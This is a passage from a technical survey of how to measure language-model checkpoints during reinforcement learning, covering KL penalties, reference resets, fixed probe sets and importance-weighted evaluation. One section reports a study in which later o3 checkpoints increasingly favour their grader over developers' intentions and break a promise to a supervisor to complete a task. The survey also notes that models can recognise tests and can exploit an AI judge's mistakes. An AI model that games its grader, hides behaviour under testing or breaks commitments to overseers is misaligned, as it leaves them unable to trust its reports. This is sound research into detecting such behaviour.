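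Clipping, which limits how much a change in a token's or response's probability can count, can also change the target. For a version of PPO with rewards between $-R$ and $R$, Huang and colleagues show that the target stays the same if the clipping range allows probability ratios from $e^{-2R/\beta}$ to $e^{2R/\beta}$, but their result doesn't guarantee this for narrower ranges.

### Resetting the reference

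Some runs periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If each stage reached its optimum before the next reset, the policy after $i$ stages would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{i r/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. This is also the optimum for a fixed reference and a penalty of $\beta/i$, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the two-response example, the better response would have probability 0.881 after one stage, 0.982 after two and 0.998 after three.

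At the first reset, the logged KL divergence drops to zero and the paired signal, recomputed with the new reference, jumps from 0 to −2, although no parameter has changed. Keeping the original reference in the formula avoids the jump in the log-ratios, but their target difference then increases in steps, from 2 to 4 to 6.

In practice, stages usually end before the policy reaches its optimum. The next target is the current policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalised, so it depends on the run's whole history up to that point. Two runs with the same prompts, rewards and settings can therefore have different targets after their first reset. The objection to the penalty is right in this case, and computing the target for each stage requires a saved copy of every reference model.

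*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with $\beta = 0.001$ and a new reference every 400 steps. The stated purpose was to balance exploration with stability. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA used $\beta = 0.0001$ and reset both the reference and the optimizer's internal state when validation scores stalled or fell. As training went on, the penalty had tended to dominate the loss and make the updates smaller. *What Broke & Why* advises against resets if the reference is meant to preserve the starting model's abilities, and recommends raising $\beta$ or stopping earlier instead.

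In actual runs, resetting the reference model can give different results from weakening the KL penalty, even though the two are equivalent at the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a separate reward model. The model's win rate against reference summaries was 62.2% with a fixed reference model and 78.1% with resets, and no weaker penalty closed the gap. They think resets lead the model to flatter regions of parameter space, where the training reward is more accurate. Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, that a strong penalty for moving away from a recent policy makes each stage easy to optimise and keeps the best responses from becoming rare.

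### Changing β or removing the penalty

Changing $\beta$ moves the target even when the reference stays fixed. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the optimal probability from 0.881 to 0.982. If the policy stays at 0.881, its paired signal changes from 0 to −2.

Developers disagree about whether to raise or lower $\beta$ during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lowers it to zero along a cosine curve, for stability early on and exploration later. *OThink-MR1* (2025) starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it, for exploration early on and stability later. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, lowers $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.001 after 40 steps and to 0 after 80. Accuracy was about 2% better than in a run with no penalty, and entropy lasted about twice as long.

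If a schedule for $\beta$ is fixed in advance, all runs that share a reference and a reward have the same sequence of targets. Under an adaptive rule, the targets can differ between runs, because $\beta$ depends on the measured KL divergence, which depends on the policy and the responses it sampled. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), for example, the program multiplies $\beta$ by 1.5 when the measured divergence is more than 20% above a goal of 0.03, and divides it by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% below. Logging $\beta$ at every step is enough to reconstruct the target.

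Several recent recipes remove the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) did so because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model, gives two further reasons: the policy diverges substantially with or without the penalty, and training is stable without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

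The source of the reward may explain part of the disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on school mathematics. With an automatic checker, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with one. When another language model judged the answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty but rose to 55.5% with one, because the penalty kept it from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

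*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without the penalty, the objective no longer refers to the starting model. Any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct responses. With a positive $\beta$ that shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the one that keeps the reference model's proportions among those responses. With $\beta = 0$, the paired signal has no zero point, although the log-ratio between two fixed responses remains comparable. Regret becomes the right loss for checking whether a checkpoint lies near a minimum, since the policy that maximises expected reward also minimises regret.

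## Fixed probe sets: keeping prompts, prefixes or whole responses constant

Measuring every checkpoint on the same text reduces many of these ambiguities. A probe set is a fixed collection of prompts, partial responses or whole responses that researchers use to measure each checkpoint. If they think of better probe text after training, they can still score all the checkpoints on it, as long as the checkpoints still exist.

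### What can stay constant

Suppose a model begins its answer to a word problem with either "Let", which starts an algebraic solution, or "Try", which starts trial and error. Algebra leads to the right answer 75% of the time, while trial and error does so 25% of the time. Between an early and a late checkpoint, the probability of "Let" rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and nothing else changes.

| What stays constant | Measurement | Early | Late |
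|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Success rate of fresh responses | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The prompt and the word "Let" | Probability that the right answer follows | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A whole response: "Let", then the right answer | Loss on "Let" | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| The same whole response | Loss on the answer | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Fixing only the prompt shows that the model improved but not how. Fixing the prefix shows that the model is no better at algebra than before. Fixing the whole response shows that the change is in the first word. Only this last method gives a true per-token loss curve, but it doesn't show what the model does after "Try".

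At a fixed prefix, researchers can measure the policy's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just one. The prefix doesn't change, so the entropy of this distribution falls only if the policy has become more certain at that point. They can also have each checkpoint complete the response from the prefix and measure how often the completions succeed.

### Fixed prompts and expected reward

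The expected reward on a prompt is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward. If the prompt and the reward function stay fixed, only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters. The expected reward is then the same function of the parameters at every checkpoint, so if its value differs between two checkpoints, their policies must differ. If the reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward is the success rate on that prompt.

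Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a language model, so estimating it takes fresh responses from each checkpoint. Using new responses is not a problem here, because they only estimate a quantity whose definition is fixed. On-policy loss on a fixed prompt is also a fixed function of the parameters, but it equals the policy's entropy, which does not measure reward.

The drawback is sampling noise. If the true success rate is 0.35, an estimate from 64 responses has a standard error of 0.06. With eight responses the standard error is 0.17, which is too large to track a single prompt's success rate through training. The loss on a fixed response has no such error, because computing it involves no sampling.

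In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured success on fixed mathematics problems during a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. They report pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@256, the share of problems solved in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
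|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the held-out ones. A probe set made of training prompts would have greatly overstated how much the model's general ability was still improving.

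Average pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions, as they did here, only because success rates change differently across prompts. On a single prompt with success rate $p$, pass@256 is $1-(1-p)^{256}$, which rises whenever $p$ does. But suppose the success rates on two prompts go from 10% and 1% to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found this kind of split on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, where training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number with a rate of zero. A separate curve for each prompt would show both changes.

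The sampling settings also have to stay constant. Raising the temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. When Yue and colleagues raised it above 1, the base model's performance dropped while the trained model's stayed fairly stable. The measured gap between two checkpoints therefore depends on the temperature.

### Where the fixed text comes from

Prefixes and whole responses require text, and every source of text leaves something out.

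| Source | Changes it shows well | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Forgetting of general knowledge and language | Ways of reasoning that are rare in that text |
| Reference solutions | Whether a known correct solution becomes more likely | Correct solutions by another method or in another style |
| Responses from the first checkpoint | Habits that training removes | Behaviour that appears later |
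| Responses from the last checkpoint | When the final behaviour arose | Habits that came and went before the end |
| A pool from all checkpoints | Temporary habits as well as lasting ones | Behaviour too rare to turn up in the samples |
| Text by people or other models | Differences between unrelated runs on one common standard | Behaviour that only this model developed |

When the text comes from one of the checkpoints, part of the trend in its average loss is guaranteed in advance. If checkpoint $s$ wrote the responses and checkpoint $t$ scores them, the average loss is

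$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_s}\big[-\ln \pi_t(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_s \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $t$, and the second is zero when $t = s$ and never negative. With enough samples from the policy's full distribution, the average loss on the last checkpoint's responses is therefore lowest at the last checkpoint, even if the run made the model worse. The average loss on the first checkpoint's responses is lowest at the start for the same reason. We can use such curves to see which tokens changed, when, and by how much.

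*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked the perplexity of the starting model's solutions during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. Perplexity rose for both correct and incorrect solutions. The rise for correct solutions was not guaranteed. A policy that only moved probability from incorrect solutions to correct ones, without changing the proportions among the correct ones, would have made every correct solution more likely. The rise suggests that these policies instead concentrated on a narrower set of solutions.

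Once a pool of responses from all checkpoints is complete, its mix stays constant, so averages over it are comparable within a run. The mix depends on how many responses came from each checkpoint, and another run would produce a different pool. Researchers can label each response with its source and plot the groups separately. To compare two runs, they can combine the pools and score every checkpoint from both runs on all the responses.

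### AlphaZero and human chess positions

Researchers used records of human games as a fixed probe set before reinforcement learning of language models became common. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess entirely from games against itself, so the positions it trained on changed as it improved. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied its checkpoints on positions from 100,000 human games. They explain that using a fixed set of human games keeps the distribution of positions from shifting with the policy.

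"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" fitted simple linear models at many checkpoints to predict human chess concepts from the internal activity of each of the network's 20 main blocks. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still had both bishops, to more complex ones, such as how freely the pieces could move. Accuracy on held-out positions showed when and where the network began to represent each concept in a form that a linear model could read. Many concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results.

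McGrath and colleagues also tracked move probabilities in a curated set of positions, mostly from openings. This corresponds to measuring a language model's next-token distribution at a fixed prefix.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that AlphaZero's games encode features that human games lack, so positions from human games could reveal only part of what AlphaZero had learned. To search for new concepts, the researchers used AlphaZero's training history to help select complex positions.

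### Probe responses written for a purpose

Researchers can design probe responses to separate possible explanations, instead of collecting text. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studied how training on one response changes the probabilities of others. For each question, the probes included the preferred and rejected responses from the training data, paraphrases of both, the preferred response with its words shuffled, the preferred response to a different question, and an unrelated sentence.

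During supervised training, the scrambled responses quickly became less likely, so the models were not just raising the probability of every text that contained the right words. Responses to other questions became more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned from another.

Ren and Sutherland then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. When DPO ran for too long, even the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect", which follows from how a model turns raw scores into probabilities.

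Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and one gradient step of size 1 on their logits lowers the probability of the third. The step changes the logits by +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95, and the probabilities become 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The second response loses more than a quarter of its probability, although the update targeted only the third, and the first response gains what the other two lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, as it is late in DPO training.

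*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) repeated this kind of measurement on code, using 500 fixed examples with several variants of each response. DPO lowered the average log-probability of every type of response in the probe set, and lowered it most for rejected code and its close variants.

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning whenever an update lowers the probability of a wrong response, so a correct probe response can become less likely even though it was never penalized. The effect should usually be weaker in on-policy training, because the policy rarely samples the very unlikely responses that cause the strongest squeezing.

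### Checking whether the text still fits the model

A constant probe set keeps loss curves comparable, but as the policy changes, the set becomes less representative of the contexts the policy usually reaches. Updating the text at each checkpoint would fix this, but the losses would no longer be comparable.

A simple check is to compare each checkpoint's likelihood for the probe text with its likelihood for its own fresh responses. In the word problem, suppose the probe set consists of first words sampled from the early checkpoint, 20% of which are "Let". The early checkpoint's average loss is 0.50 on both the probe set and its own fresh samples. The late checkpoint's loss is 1.33 on the probe set and 0.50 on its own samples. This gap of 0.83 suggests that the probe text is no longer typical of what the model writes.

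Passing this check doesn't guarantee good coverage. If every first word in the probe set were "Let", the late checkpoint would have a loss of only 0.22, even though 20% of its responses begin with "Try" and the set contains none of those. A second check scores the current checkpoint's fresh responses with the model that wrote the probe text. If that model assigns many of them very low probability, the policy has probably developed behaviour that the probe set lacks. This second check can't be used when people wrote the probe text, because they don't assign probabilities to responses.

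Yue and colleagues made this second comparison for the base and final models. They had Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with reinforcement learning write 16 responses to each of two problems from the 2024 AIME, and computed the perplexity of both sets of responses under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's most predictable responses, so reinforcement learning had apparently not led the model to write text that was unlikely under the base model.

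Two problems are a very small sample, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* found the same tendency with 16 responses per problem on whole test sets. As training went on, the policies' responses had increasingly low perplexity under the base model. In these runs, late responses were still likely under the starting model, while the starting model's responses became less likely under the later policies. Text from a late checkpoint would therefore suit both the starting model and the later policies better than text from the first checkpoint, although it omits habits the policy abandoned during training.

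Perplexity can hide rare but important changes because it averages over tokens. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.3 on each has a perplexity of 1.350. If the base model gives one of those tokens a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 1.359, but the response becomes about 740 times less likely. It is safer to look at the whole distribution of token losses, especially the largest ones.

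### Comparing two models at every token

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba made such a token-level comparison. They took responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning and, at every position, computed the next-token distributions of that model and its base model given the same prefix.

They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average, it is

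$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays the same when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, and it never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If $P$ splits its probability 50–50 between two tokens and $Q$ splits it 90–10, the divergence is 0.10, close to the study's threshold for a high value.

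The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it, with 32 responses to each 2024 AIME problem. One version was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and no KL penalty. The other was trained with SimpleRL, which uses GRPO with tighter constraints. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the beginning of responses, where a model often chooses its approach, and it rose again slightly near the end.

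Meng and colleagues scored each method on its own model's responses, so the two percentages come from different texts. That difference alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose two trained models both match the base model at 99% of positions in routine calculations and at 70% of positions where they choose a method. If one model's responses contain equal amounts of each, about 85% of its positions match. If the other's are 95% calculation, about 98% match. DAPO probably did change the model more, since its accuracy was also much higher, but measuring how much more would require scoring both trained models on both sets of responses.

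The main analysis also makes the agreement look closer than it is, because it kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, as the sampling procedure did. If a token's probability rises from 0.71 to 0.99, it is the only token left in both cases, so the measured divergence is zero. With full distributions and one alternative token, the divergence would be 0.09. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions on the 2025 AIME and still found that most positions hardly changed.

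Where the distributions did differ, reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of high-divergence positions for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. At only about 5% of these positions did DAPO's most likely token have a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

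Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did. The supervised version of Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 42,000 worked solutions, diverged more from the base model, and the differences were spread throughout its responses. It also ranked more tokens highly that the base model had given low probability. In a separate comparison with the same dataset size and number of steps for both methods, supervised training changed the parameters 2.4 times as much in the 32B model and 6.9 times as much in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

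### Swapping tokens between the models

A small average difference could still matter if it falls on important tokens. Meng and colleagues tested this by letting one model write a response and replacing its token with one from the other model wherever the two models' divergence exceeded a threshold. After a set number of replacements, they let the first model finish alone. The table shows how many tokens actually had to change for accuracy on the 2024 AIME to approach the other model's level.

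| Experiment with Qwen2.5-32B | Tokens changed per response | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens in base responses | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| Base tokens in SimpleRL responses | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens in base responses | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| Base tokens in DAPO responses | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

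Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so no single token was decisive. As in the word-problem example, but on a larger scale, a few choices of direction account for most of the improvement, while the rest of the text remains almost as predictable as before. Averaging the loss over a fixed response would largely hide those choices.

Meng and colleagues also tracked how Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed during DAPO training by evaluating checkpoints on a fixed set of responses from the last one, checkpoint 200. Divergence from the base model grew throughout training, fastest at the positions where it was already largest. The overlap between the strongly changed positions at each checkpoint and those at the last rose slowly at first, then rapidly near the end. This overlap had to reach 100% at checkpoint 200, so only its path there is informative. Because all the text came from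 the last checkpoint, the analysis could not detect behaviors that appeared during training and disappeared before the end.

Fixed tokens can also be used to compare checkpoints with other models. *SRFT* (2025) used the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as reference models and measured how much each checkpoint's predictions differed from theirs on the same tokens. A model that received supervised training and then reinforcement learning moved back towards the base model during reinforcement learning, while its performance improved. Two checkpoints with the same three distances could still differ on many individual tokens.

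### Is another model's text unnatural?

A checkpoint processing a response it did not generate may be in a context it would never reach by itself, and its predictions there could be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The token-swapping results seem to support this concern. Substituting fewer than 30 base-model tokens was enough to erase SimpleRL's gains, although most of the replacements looked plausible and many were interchangeable with the originals to a human reader.

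However, foreign text does not seem to be harmful in itself. In the reverse experiment, tokens from the trained model tripled the base model's accuracy, although they were just as foreign to it. On the 2025 AIME, the base model with about 13 SimpleRL tokens per response scored above 14%, while SimpleRL alone scored 12.7%. The content of the inserted tokens evidently mattered more than their origin. AlphaZero is also encouraging, because its network represented many human concepts when given positions from human games, although it had not trained on those games.

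The loss on a fixed response is a fixed function of the parameters, so it can be compared across checkpoints however strange the response is. The worry is about what the loss means. When the response is natural for a checkpoint, the loss describes behavior in a situation the model is likely to reach, but when the response is very unnatural, it describes only how the model would behave if somebody put it there. The likelihood check helps to tell these cases apart, and researchers can also plot probe responses that remain likely throughout the run separately from those that do not.

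### Giving every checkpoint the same extra training

Sometimes even natural, fixed prompts cannot distinguish two policies. For example, a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend respond the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the models believed about the grader.

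The experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. One copy of a checkpoint was trained on synthetic documents in which, for example, the grader preferred double quotes in program code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single quotes, and a second copy was trained on the reverse. If the code from both copies followed the grader's supposed preference, the checkpoint counted as favouring the grader. Three coding habits, six pairings of authorities and two directions made 36 trained copies per checkpoint, all tested on the same 14 coding evaluations.

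On average, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was the leadership, users or a fictional EU law. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

In another test, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. For this test, the documents described one of the two, the grader or the leadership, as valuing honesty and the other as valuing task completion.

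| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues put the preferences into training documents partly because models sometimes recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test. This is a problem for fixed prompts in general, because if later checkpoints are better at recognising tests, what an unchanged prompt measures can change during the run.

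Checkpoints trained on the same documents may still form different beliefs. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason at greater length. The small changes in the pairings without the grader are evidence against such a general explanation, and Højmark and colleagues tested several alternatives but found none that adequately explained the trend. After the extra training, both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the original had, so the difference between two copies is a better basis for comparing checkpoints than the behaviour of either copy alone.

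## Reweighting old responses with importance weights

Fixed probe text can become less typical of the policy's own responses during training. Importance weights allow old responses to be used to estimate an average over the current policy's responses without generating new ones. Each old response counts for more if it has become more likely under the current policy than when it was generated, and for less if it has become less likely.

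This is called off-policy evaluation. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes its use in robotics, marketing and medicine, where trying out a new policy can be expensive, risky or unethical. For a language model, it saves time because the model can score all the tokens of a stored response in parallel but has to generate a new response one token at a time. It also avoids having to collect human ratings of the stored responses again.

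### Deriving the weights

Let $\mu$ be the old policy, $\pi$ the current one, and $f(y)$ any number computed from a response, such as its reward or its loss. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[w(y) f(y)], \qquad w(y) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

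An agent that calls tools also receives text from its environment, and the probability of that text is usually unknown. Elliott and colleagues show that the importance weight can be computed without it. If a search engine returns a certain page for a certain query 30% of the time, the factor 0.3 appears in the episode's probability under both policies and cancels in their ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's own tokens. This requires the environment to behave the same way for both policies.

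In the earlier example, the probability of action A rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The weights are $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for A and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for B.

| Action | Share of old samples | Weight | Loss under the current policy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.303 | 0.230 |

The products add up to 0.325, the loss that fresh samples would give. Without the weights, the old samples give 1.204.

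The identity holds only if the old policy gives a positive probability to every response that the current policy can produce. Language models meet this support condition because they give every token a positive probability, but programs that cut off unlikely tokens during sampling break it. Even when the condition holds, the estimate can be unreliable if the old policy rarely produced a response that the current one often produces. If the old policy chose B once in 1,000 times and the current one chooses it half the time, B has a weight of 500. A set of 1,000 old samples has a 37% chance of containing no B, in which case the estimated share of B is 0. The estimate is 0.5 with one B and 1 with two.

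Jiang and Li point out that the current policy must also not depend on the samples used to evaluate it. A run's own training rollouts violate this requirement because training on them made the highest-scoring responses more probable. Those responses have both high rewards and large weights, so the estimate is likely to be too high. Using responses set aside for evaluation avoids this problem.

### Effective sample size

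Unequal weights make an estimate less reliable because a few responses can dominate it. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, express as a fraction of the $N$ responses:

$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{N} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The ratio of effective to actual sample size is 1 for on-policy data and $1/1.64 = 0.61$ in the two-action example, so 1,000 old samples count as about 610. This is only a rule of thumb, because the formula ignores the quantity being averaged. In this example, the weighted estimate of the loss is about five times as precise as one from the same number of fresh samples, because the old policy chose the rare, high-loss action B more often.

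Long responses are much harder to reweight because their weights are products of many token ratios. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that token probabilities typically change by about 5%. Over $T$ tokens, the log-weight is roughly normal with a variance of $0.0025\,T$. Its mean must be $-0.00125\,T$, because weights average 1 under the old policy. The average squared weight is then $e^{0.0025\,T}$, and the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-0.0025\,T}$ of the total.

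| Tokens per response | Median weight | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 | about 1 part in 10¹¹ |

The effective sample size computed from an actual set of responses is never below one, so it can look far better than the value in the last row. It looks better because the responses with enormous weights are missing from the set.

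Effective sample size is also somewhat too pessimistic at this extreme. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one. For 10,000 tokens that is $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000 responses, whereas the table implies 70 billion old responses for every effective one. The table's figure is larger because the variance of the weights comes mostly from responses even rarer than those that contribute most to their average. The rule gives only a rough magnitude, because half of the current policy's responses have weights above $e^{12.5}$ and only one old response in 3.5 million has a weight that large.

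### Measured values in language-model training

The calculation assumes independent changes of equal spread, but real changes are less even. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Qwen3 models on responses from a sampler that kept the initial weights. Early in one set of runs, 1% of the tokens accounted for 78% of the total change in log-probability. They show that, for the same average change, such heavy tails lower the effective sample size further.

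In the runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, even for single tokens. The average log-ratio was then −0.15 per token. If the log-ratios were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be 0.55, eleven times the value assumed above. At that rate, a 100-token response would have an average log-weight of −15, or a typical weight of about 3 in 10 million. The learning rate strongly affects how soon this happens, so step 11 is not a general limit.

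*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured weights for whole responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effective share was 1.0 in on-policy training with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, but 0.55 in a tool-use task with responses of up to 12,288 tokens. The tasks and hardware also differed, so length may not be the only reason. By the formula above, token ratios with a standard deviation of only 0.007 would produce a share of 0.55 at the full length. When the sampler lagged by up to ten updates in a mathematics run, the effective sample size collapsed, and then the KL divergence rose sharply and accuracy fell.

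### Repairs and their biases

Most repairs reduce variance but add some bias. The table shows the estimated success rate under several of them in the two-action example, assuming A is the right answer and there are many old samples. The true success rate is 0.90.

| Treatment of the weights | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | 0.90 |
| Weights capped at 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Square roots of the weights, then normalised | 0.75 |
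| No weights | 0.50 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.90 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.90 |

**Clipping** replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. Piché and colleagues used a cap of 5. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of capping or discarding large weights, and a cap of 8 on whole-response weights delayed collapse the longest. Clipping reduces the influence of responses that have become much more likely, so when rewards are never negative, it makes the estimate too low. This error grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the responses. A curve of clipped averages can therefore level off while the true success rate is still rising.

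The most extreme option is to omit the weights altogether. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), this removes the variance that large weights cause but introduces a bias that grows with the gap between the policies.

Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 is gentler. In *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) choose the largest power that keeps the effective sample size above a target, and prove that the resulting weights are exact for a policy between the old and the current one. If we take square roots in the example, that policy chooses A 75% of the time. The power depends on how far the policy has moved, so this method would measure different checkpoints under different in-between policies.

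Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product keeps weights moderate at any length. But *VESPO* (2026) points out that it can give responses of different lengths the same weight even when their true weights differ. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the true weight is about 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response, but the geometric mean is 1.01 for both.

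**Self-normalised weights** divide each weight by the average weight in the sample. If six of ten old samples are A, the exact weights give an impossible success rate of $0.6 \times 1.8 = 1.08$, while self-normalised weights give 0.93. However, the self-normalised estimate is biased when the sample is small. A single sample always gets a weight of 1, so the estimate averages 0.50, the old policy's success rate. The average rises to 0.70 with two samples and 0.88 with ten. When one response has nearly all the weight, a large sample behaves like a very small one and the bias returns.

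**Per-step weights** use only the ratios up to the token in question, because later tokens cannot affect an earlier loss or reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t f_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_t w_{1:t}\, f_t\Big], \qquad w_{1:t} = \prod_{s \le t} \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\mu(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}.$$

Multiplying each token's loss by only the probability ratios up to that token adds no bias. This helps with losses on tokens near the start of a response, but not with a single reward at the end, which still needs the product of the ratios over the whole response.

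Many training programs use only the ratio at the current token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one such ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not how often the policy reaches that prefix. In the earlier word problem, the probability of starting with "Let" rose from 0.2 to 0.8, while the success rate after each first word stayed the same. The ratio at the answer is 1, so using it alone leaves the estimated success rate at 0.35. Including the ratio for the first word, which is 4 for "Let" and 0.25 for "Try", gives the correct 0.65.

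Small errors of this kind can add up over a response. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate upper bounds on the error of a training objective built from single-token ratios. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound is 1,677, although the reward never exceeds 1. Their tightest bound is between 4 and 8. These bounds describe worst cases, so the actual error may be small, but neither bound guarantees that it is.

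For long tasks, *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) weights each state by the ratio of how often the two policies visit it, instead of weighting whole trajectories. This helps in a small grid, where many paths lead to the same square. In text generation, the state is the entire prefix and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so the ratio of visits is the same product of token ratios as before. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, likewise find that without a repeating structure to exploit, off-policy evaluation is feasible only when the two policies are close.

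**Doubly robust estimates** add a learned value function, which predicts the reward, and use weights only to correct its mistakes. For a single decision the estimate is

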